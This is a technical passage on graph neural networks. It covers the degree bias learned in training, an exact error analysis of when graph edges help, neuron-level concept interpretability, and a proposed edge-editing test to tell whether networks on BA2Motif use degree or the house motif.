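$$f(G) = w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i d_i x_i$$

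where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, $d_i$ is its degree, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights for own and neighbouring features. If every node has degree $r$, the output is $(w_1 + r w_2)\cdot\sum_i x_i$, which depends only on the sum of the features, as the label does.

Gradient descent tends towards the smallest weights that fit such data. Suppose $r = 5$, each node has a single feature, and $w_1 + 5w_2$ must equal 26. Ignoring the graph requires $w_1 = 26$ and $w_2 = 0$, with a sum of squares of 676. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 5$, the sum of squares is 26. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that training leads to $w_2 = r w_1$ in general. This inductive bias comes from the training procedure, and here it favours using the graph.

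The preference is harmless if the test graphs are also regular, whatever their degree. With $w_2 = 5w_1$, node $i$ has a total weight proportional to $1 + 5d_i$. In a graph where every node has 10 links, all the weights are 51 and the prediction does not change. But in a star with 20 nodes, the centre has a weight of 96, which is 16 times the weight of 6 on each end node. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that as the star grows, its centre alone determines the prediction, although the label depends equally on all nodes.

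They tested the argument by training a network on 5-regular graphs and changing only the edges of the test graphs. Accuracy was 100 per cent on other regular graphs and on graphs with independently random edges, 98.0 and 93.2 per cent on two kinds of BA graph, and 75.9 per cent on stars. The order of these results fits the theory better than the accuracies themselves do. If the features were independent with a mean of zero, as in Sum, and the weights had fully converged, the formula would give roughly 66 per cent on stars and 87 per cent on the sparsest random graphs. The experiment must have departed from at least one of these conditions.

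Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also made real graphs more regular by adding edges between nodes with few links, using a feature to distinguish the new edges from the original ones. Accuracy improved for all the architectures and datasets they tried. On Proteins, GraphConv rose from 73.1 to 75.5 per cent, above the score without edges. The original structure of those graphs had apparently been useful, but the network had used it badly. Removing edges therefore tests only whether a given network benefits from them, not whether they contain information.

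### When graph structure should help

A more recent analysis predicts when the edges ought to help. Ayday, Sabanayagam and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)*, derive the error of linear GNNs on node-level tasks exactly, where earlier work had mostly given upper bounds. They split the target and the network's node vectors into graph frequencies. Let $t_i$ be the strength of the target in component $i$ and $s_i$ the strength of the node vectors after filtering. With the terms of their formula collected, and with no prior preference for any direction of the target, the error is

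$$R = \sum_i \frac{c\,(s_i^2 + c\,t_i)}{(s_i + c)^2}$$

where $c$ is the variance of the label noise divided by the number of training nodes.

With $c = 0.1$, removing a component that matters to the target ($t_i = 1$) adds 1 to the error, while keeping it at the right strength ($s_i = 1$) adds only 0.09. Removing an irrelevant component ($t_i = 0$) adds nothing, while keeping it at $s_i = 1$ adds 0.08. The error is lowest when $s_i = t_i$ for every component. If the raw features already have the right strengths, a filter that changes them adds error, so ignoring the graph is best. The edges help when filtering brings the features closer to the target.

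This explains some results that homophily alone cannot. Ayday and colleagues made two separate copies of the citation network Cora, with identical features, and labelled each node by the copy it belonged to. Linked nodes therefore always had the same label, yet a GCN did no better than guessing. Every node had a twin with the same features and surroundings but the opposite label, so the GCN could not distinguish them. The GCN did well when random features replaced the copied ones. Adding edges between nodes with different labels also raised the GCN's accuracy on another network, Squirrel.

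Ayday and colleagues also define a misalignment score, which measures how much of the target the filtered features cannot express. The standard benchmarks Cora and Citeseer have low scores, and GCNs do well on them. On Wikipedia, which has a high score, a model that placed the edges and features side by side without combining them did better than a GCN. A researcher who tested only on Cora might conclude that GCNs generally make good use of graph structure.

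The exact formula requires strong assumptions, including that the network is linear and that the features and targets share the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. Experiments with nonlinear networks showed similar trends. The analysis is also about predicting a value for each node, so it does not apply directly to BA2Motif. It is better suited to judging whether removing the edges should matter on a dataset than to finding which rule a particular network has learned.

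### Neurons that respond to degree

Researchers can also examine individual neurons inside the network. A neuron here is one entry of the node vectors at a given layer, so it has one value per node. *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* (Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) compares these values with concepts such as "has more than five neighbours" or "is next to a carbon atom". It searches for the best match among combinations of simple concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not".

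Let $C$ be the nodes that satisfy a concept and $N$ the nodes where the neuron's value $b_i$ exceeds a threshold. The matching score for one graph is

$$\frac{|C \cap N|}{|C \cup N|} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i \in C \cap N} b_i}{\sum_i b_i}$$

The first factor measures the overlap between the two sets, and the second is the proportion of the neuron's total activity that falls within the overlap. The threshold is the one that gives the best average score over the dataset.

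In the five-node graph from the first section, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(d-1)$ has the values 1, 1, 2, 1 and 0 at nodes a to e. The best threshold for each of three concepts gives these scores:

| Concept | Nodes | Overlap | Share of activity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has at least two links | a, b, c, d | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Belongs to the triangle | a, b, c | 3/4 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| Has at least three links | c | 1 | 2/5 | 0.40 |

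The method would correctly describe this neuron as a detector of nodes with at least two links, but if that concept were missing from the list, it would select the triangle instead. A list of concepts therefore has the same weakness as a pair of masks, although logical combinations make the list much longer.

Xuanyuan and colleagues applied the method to three-layer GINs, with a GCN for one dataset. In a network trained on molecules, some neurons responded to carbon rings and others to NO₂ groups, which are known to cause mutations. Another network was trained to tell action films from romances by which actors had worked together, and almost all its active neurons responded to degree. One was active at nodes with at most seven links and pushed the prediction towards "action", while another was active at nodes with at most five and pushed it towards "romance". Many of these neurons had a perfect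 score of 1. These results are evidence of a degree rule in a real dataset that does not depend on CAM or integrated gradients.

A neuron can match a concept without affecting the prediction. Xuanyuan and colleagues found that setting a neuron to zero was an unreliable test of its importance because the networks had redundant neurons. The molecular network, for example, had at least three detectors for NO₂, so the others could compensate if one was removed. They instead measured a neuron's importance as the variance of its contributions to the class logits in the readout. A neuron that adds 2 to the logits of both classes has an importance of zero because it does not help to choose between them. If it adds 2 to one and subtracts 2 from the other, its importance is 4.

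By this measure, the most important neurons had matching scores of around 0.5, so the concepts described them only moderately well. Longer training also made neurons harder to describe. Two networks trained on molecular data, one for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and the other for 400, had the same test accuracy, but the second had clearly lower matching scores. On a dataset of online discussions, the first 50 epochs improved accuracy and lowered the scores only slightly. After that, the scores fell sharply while accuracy hardly improved. A network may keep changing internally after its accuracy has levelled off, so a description of its neurons applies to one stage of training.

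The importance measure uses the existing weights between neurons and the output, and it does not show what would happen if a group of neurons changed. A match between a neuron and a concept is therefore not enough for a mechanistic explanation, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines as, among other things, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. Removing all three NO₂ detectors at once would be more informative than removing one.

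Some neurons also respond to several unrelated concepts, which is one reason why later work often studies combinations of neurons. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to the GNN inside GraphCast, a weather model. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions $w_j$ and approximates each node vector as a weighted sum of just a few of them:

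$$h_v \approx \sum_j a_{v,j}\, w_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_{v,j} = 0$$

Researchers don't need to list the concepts in advance, as they do when matching neurons, but they still have to interpret each direction afterwards. In GraphCast, they can compare the directions with known weather features. In BA2Motif, they could check whether a direction that seems to represent houses stays inactive for a triangle or square on its own.

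### A conflict test for BA2Motif

The average-degree rule and the house rule give the same label to every ordinary BA2Motif graph, so a test must alter the graphs to distinguish the rules. The test below is a proposal, not a reported experiment.

A cycle graph from the test set has 25 nodes and 25 edges. Adding an edge between two unlinked nodes of its tree gives it 26 edges and an average degree of $52/25 = 2.08$, exactly as in the house class. The graph still contains no house, because a house has two cycles that share an edge, while an extra edge in the tree creates only one new cycle, separate from the original one. The degree rule therefore predicts "house" for this graph, while the house rule predicts "cycle".

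The opposite edit deletes an edge from the tree in a house graph, which leaves the house intact and lowers the average degree to 2.00. Without this edit, a network that labelled every unfamiliar graph "cycle" would appear to follow the house rule.

| Graph | Edges | Average degree | Degree rule | House rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle graph with an added tree edge | 26 | 2.08 | House | Cycle |
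| House graph without one tree edge | 25 | 2.00 | Cycle | House |
| House graph with an added tree edge | 27 | 2.16 | House | House |
| Cycle graph without one tree edge | 24 | 1.92 | Cycle | Cycle |

Both edits produce graphs unlike any in the training set. An added edge creates a second, separate cycle, and a deleted edge splits the graph into two pieces. A surprising prediction could therefore be mostly a reaction to the unfamiliar structure, not a result of either rule. The last two rows of the table are controls because they have the same unfamiliar structures, but both rules give the same label. If a network fails on the controls, its predictions on the first two rows are hard to interpret. Deleting an edge whose ends both have other links keeps the graph as ordinary as possible, because no node becomes isolated.

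The position of the added edge matters too. Joining two nodes that are two links apart creates a triangle, and joining nodes three links apart creates a square. A house contains both shapes, so a network that had learned to recognise only part of a house might output "house". Joining nodes at least five links apart avoids this problem by creating a ring of six or more nodes, though some of the trees may be too compact to have such a pair. If edges were tested at several distances and the network output "house" only when the edge completed a triangle, it would probably be using triangles.

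The CAM results for networks of different depths lead to the following predictions for cycle graphs with an added edge that makes a long ring. The middle column repeats the average AUROCs on BA2Motif.

| Network | CAM: motif / degree | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| GIN or GraphConv, one layer | 0.78 / 1.00 | House |
| GESN | 0.78 / 1.00 | House |
| PNA, five layers | 0.77 / 0.97 | House |
| GraphConv, two layers | 0.83 / 0.96 | Mostly house |
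| GIN, two layers | 0.83 / 0.74 | Mixed, with "house" more common when the weights are small |
| GraphConv, five layers | 0.95 / 0.67 | Cycle |
| GIN, five layers | 0.96 / 0.61 | Cycle |

The one-layer networks are a check on the test itself, because they can be accurate on BA2Motif only by relying on degree. If one-layer GINs did not predict "house" after the edit, the edit would be changing something other than what the experimenter intended.

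The change in the logits is a stricter check than the predicted label. For a network that adds up degrees, an extra edge in the tree has the same effect as the extra edge in a house, so the difference between its two logits should be about the same for an edited cycle graph as for an ordinary house graph. The edit should barely change the logits of a network that detects houses.

The predictions for the five-layer networks are the least certain. A deep network could locate the cycles and count the links there without recognising a house. CAM would give the motif high scores, but the network would predict "house" after the addition because the new ring adds more links to count. The addition alone cannot distinguish this strategy from adding up degrees, since both respond to the extra edge. The deletion can distinguish them because it leaves the house and its cycles intact. A network that counts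 only the links around cycles would still predict "house", while one that adds up degrees would predict "cycle". Unlike the motif mask, the two edits together can show whether the network's prediction depends on an actual house.

The experimenter should edit each test graph in several places and repeat the test on networks trained from many seeds. If five-layer GINs predicted "cycle" after the addition, "house" after the deletion, and the correct class on both controls, that would be evidence, independent of the explainer, that they use the motif. If they made the opposite predictions after the addition and the deletion but were still correct on both controls, their predictions would depend on the number of edges, even though their CAM scores match the motif almost perfectly.
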